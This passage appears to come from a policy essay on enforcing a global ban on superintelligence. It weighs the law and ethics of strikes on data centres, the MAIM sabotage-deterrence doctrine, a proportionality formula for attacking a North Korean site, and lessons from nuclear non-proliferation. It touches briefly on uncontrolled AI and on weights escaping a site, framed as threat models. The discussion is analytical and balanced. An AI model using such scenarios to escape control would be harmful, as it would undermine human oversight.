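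Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent and argues that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Historians disagree about that. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the strike led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A strike on a data centre might likewise destroy the building but lead the government to hide the next one. Osirak shows that a state can carry out such an attack and escape serious punishment, but it is poor evidence that the attack was lawful, and the evidence that the attack worked is mixed.

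Scher and colleagues also cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples, too, show that states take such actions but don't establish that they are entitled to. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within weeks of the 2025 strikes, so the attacks made its remaining nuclear work harder to monitor.

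A treaty can partly change the law for its members. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Countries that signed the AI treaty could consent in advance to limited action on their soil, though lawyers disagree about whether such consent binds a government that later withdraws it. A treaty can't remove the Charter's protection from a country that never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance ready to strike countries outside it would be "extraordinary".

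The Security Council offers the safest legal route. It has considerable freedom to decide what counts as a threat to peace, and in 2014 it included the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could declare an unmonitored attempt to build superintelligence such a threat, order every country to allow inspections, and authorise force if one refused. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. Those countries host nearly all of the leading developers, so this route would be least effective against the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

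### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from what a government would fear if a rival were about to build superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. The government would therefore try to stop the project, first with covert sabotage, then with cyberattacks and, if necessary, missiles. A rival that expected this would have little to gain from racing. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation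 after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly warrants a missile strike. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares this to cutting a salami slice by slice. Work in hidden or scattered data centres might also escape notice. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

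In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that deterrence has a usable line, which a state crosses when a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They also think deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

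Vagueness is less of a problem when everyone agrees that an act is hostile, as when a country disables a power grid. A developer that lets its models run a few more experiments each month may not think it has crossed any line, and its government may not know. Congress would have difficulty defining automated AI research for a domestic ban, and that difficulty becomes much more dangerous when a wrong guess could start a war.

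It is also unclear whether the sabotage would work. Mazarr, of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the same case earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have poor security and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. A saboteur might need to hit only the few most important sites.

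*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that sabotage also depends on a laboratory being secure enough to keep criminals from stealing its models, yet open enough for a rival state to watch and disrupt it. Better protection for model weights, which nearly every safety law encourages, would also make spying harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, governments could threaten them only with missiles.

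An attack could also lead to a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China might then decide that living with an American superintelligence was less dangerous than trying to stop it, which would make its threat to attack less credible. Rehman and colleagues fear instead that each side would watch the other so anxiously that it would attack on a false alarm. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

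Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. Agreed warnings and gradual escalation would make sabotage less chaotic. Once both sides could watch and disrupt each other, they might also prefer a verified agreement to constant threats.

This reply is persuasive if governments already believe that one of them is about to gain total power. Mazarr finds little sign of that belief in Washington or Beijing. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could disarm the other. A doctrine of sabotage is meant to manage the fear that a rival will gain total power, but if Mazarr is right, announcing one might create that fear.

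Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and strengthen their defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to prevent conflict through resilience without disrupting American progress. These plans are much less likely to start a war, but they would offer little protection if the first uncontrolled superintelligence could defeat every defence at once, the case that most worries supporters of a ban.

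MAIM and the draft treaty both threaten data centres, but a developer would have a clearer idea of how to avoid being targeted under the treaty, which would specify how much computing power it may use and how to clear itself of suspicion. Under MAIM, the developer would have to guess how much progress a foreign government would tolerate.

### A nuclear-armed state that refuses inspection

Yudkowsky considers a hard case in which North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a large data centre that it won't let anyone inspect. He thinks the United States and China should tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if it isn't shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would lead to its own destruction. If the two countries let North Korea's arsenal deter them,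 any nuclear power could ignore the ban.

Philosophers and theologians have long required a just war to be a last resort, to have a reasonable chance of success and to do less harm than it prevents. All three conditions are difficult to meet here.

Before a strike, the allies could intercept shipments of chips and spare parts, sabotage the power supply, or offer food, fuel and a guarantee against invasion in return for inspections. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex but instead made a deal that froze plutonium production there for about eight years. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. For AI, eight years might be long enough to solve the safety problem, or the target country might use them to build a second site in secret.

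A strike would succeed only if it hit the right building before the dangerous model existed or left the site. Destroying the chips would set the project back by months or years, depending on whether the country could get more, but would achieve very little if someone had already copied the weights elsewhere. The allies could also be wrong about what was inside. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq turned out not to have any.

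Proportionality depends on how likely the data centre is to cause a catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability that it would lead to human extinction if nobody stopped it, and *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this. Let *w* be the chance that the strike starts a war, and *D* the number of deaths in that war. With 8 billion people alive, the strike saves lives on balance when

*p* > (*w* × *D*) / (*s* × 8 billion).

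The table assumes that a strike has a 50% chance of success.

| Target | Chance of war | Deaths in that war | A strike saves lives on balance if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country without nuclear weapons | 10% | 100,000 | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) |
| Country with a small nuclear arsenal | 10% | 10 million | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |
| Nuclear superpower | 10% | 5 billion | 12.5% (1 in 8) |
| Nuclear superpower | 50% | 5 billion | 62.5% (5 in 8) |

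The 5 billion figure comes from a 2022 estimate of deaths, mostly from famine, in a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The other numbers are invented. If the strike had only a 5% chance of success, every threshold would be ten times higher, and no probability could justify attacking a superpower.

In this formula, *p* must be the probability that one particular data centre would cause extinction, given what the allies knew about its chips, staff and purpose. That probability would normally be far below 10%, even for a person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century, because the 10% covers every developer over many decades.

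Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky is, could justify a strike even on a superpower if the evidence showed that it was close to building one. In the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the typical AI specialist put the chance of extinction from all AI by 2100 at 3%. A specialist with that estimate could not justify attacking a superpower under any row of the table, and could justify striking a country like North Korea only if the intelligence about the site was strong enough. A sceptic who thinks the danger is negligible would consider any such strike an unprovoked attack on a data centre.

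The formula is also open to the objection from Bostrom's mugger when *p* is very low. A threshold of 1 in 400,000 would let a government bomb a weak country on little more than a suspicion, but not a stronger country suspected of the same thing. That is a good reason to require solid evidence and an independent decision before any strike, even when the formula favours one.

A threat of force can be worth making even if the allies hope never to carry it out. If North Korea believes the threat and complies with the ban, nobody dies. If it thinks the allies are bluffing and breaks the ban, the allies must choose between launching a dangerous strike and letting the violation stand. The threat is most useful when the allies would really act on it, so they still have to weigh the danger of a strike against the danger of a broken ban.

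### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of a worldwide ban often point to nuclear weapons as evidence that countries can restrain a dangerous technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Governments slowed the spread without a world dictatorship, though *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a dictatorship could prevent the weapons from spreading everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow the spread while they were enemies.

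The comparison gives less support to the case for airstrikes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 doesn't authorise any member to bomb another. If inspectors find a violation, they can report it to the Security Council, which has usually responded with sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea gave up weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and, in 2007, in Syria, but it acted outside the treaty. Countries obey most treaties because they benefit, want others to obey, or would lose trade and allies if they broke the rules.

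A supporter of the AI treaty can answer that the nuclear system has survived failures that a ban on superintelligence could not. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built its bombs despite sanctions, and no global catastrophe followed. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, a system that stops most countries but not all of them only postpones the disaster. This is a good reason to want stronger enforcement than nuclear weapons have had, but it doesn't show that governments would agree to it.

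The nuclear bargain also let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The AI treaty would have to bind the strongest countries first, since they are the closest to building superintelligence. They would give up something of enormous commercial value, whereas a country that renounced nuclear weapons could keep its nuclear power stations.

A treaty on AI might be easier to enforce than one on nuclear weapons in one respect. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country that secretly builds it gains nothing, whereas a secret nuclear bomb is a weapon the country can control. A government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. The treaty's drafters rely heavily on this argument, but it applies only to governments that share their view of the danger, and the governments most tempted to cheat would be those that thought they could keep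 control.

Nuclear agreements also grew out of smaller ones. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. MIRI suggests a similar path for the United States and China, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other before major training runs. They would limit training later, after testing ways to verify the limits.

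Scher and colleagues also mention a way to enforce the limits without missiles. American and Chinese officials could install switches inside each other's large chip clusters, so that if one country left the agreement, the other could permanently disable its clusters. Using a switch would kill nobody and take much less time than planning an airstrike. But each government would have to trust a rival with the power to destroy computers that its own economy depended on, and both would have to guard the switches against hackers.
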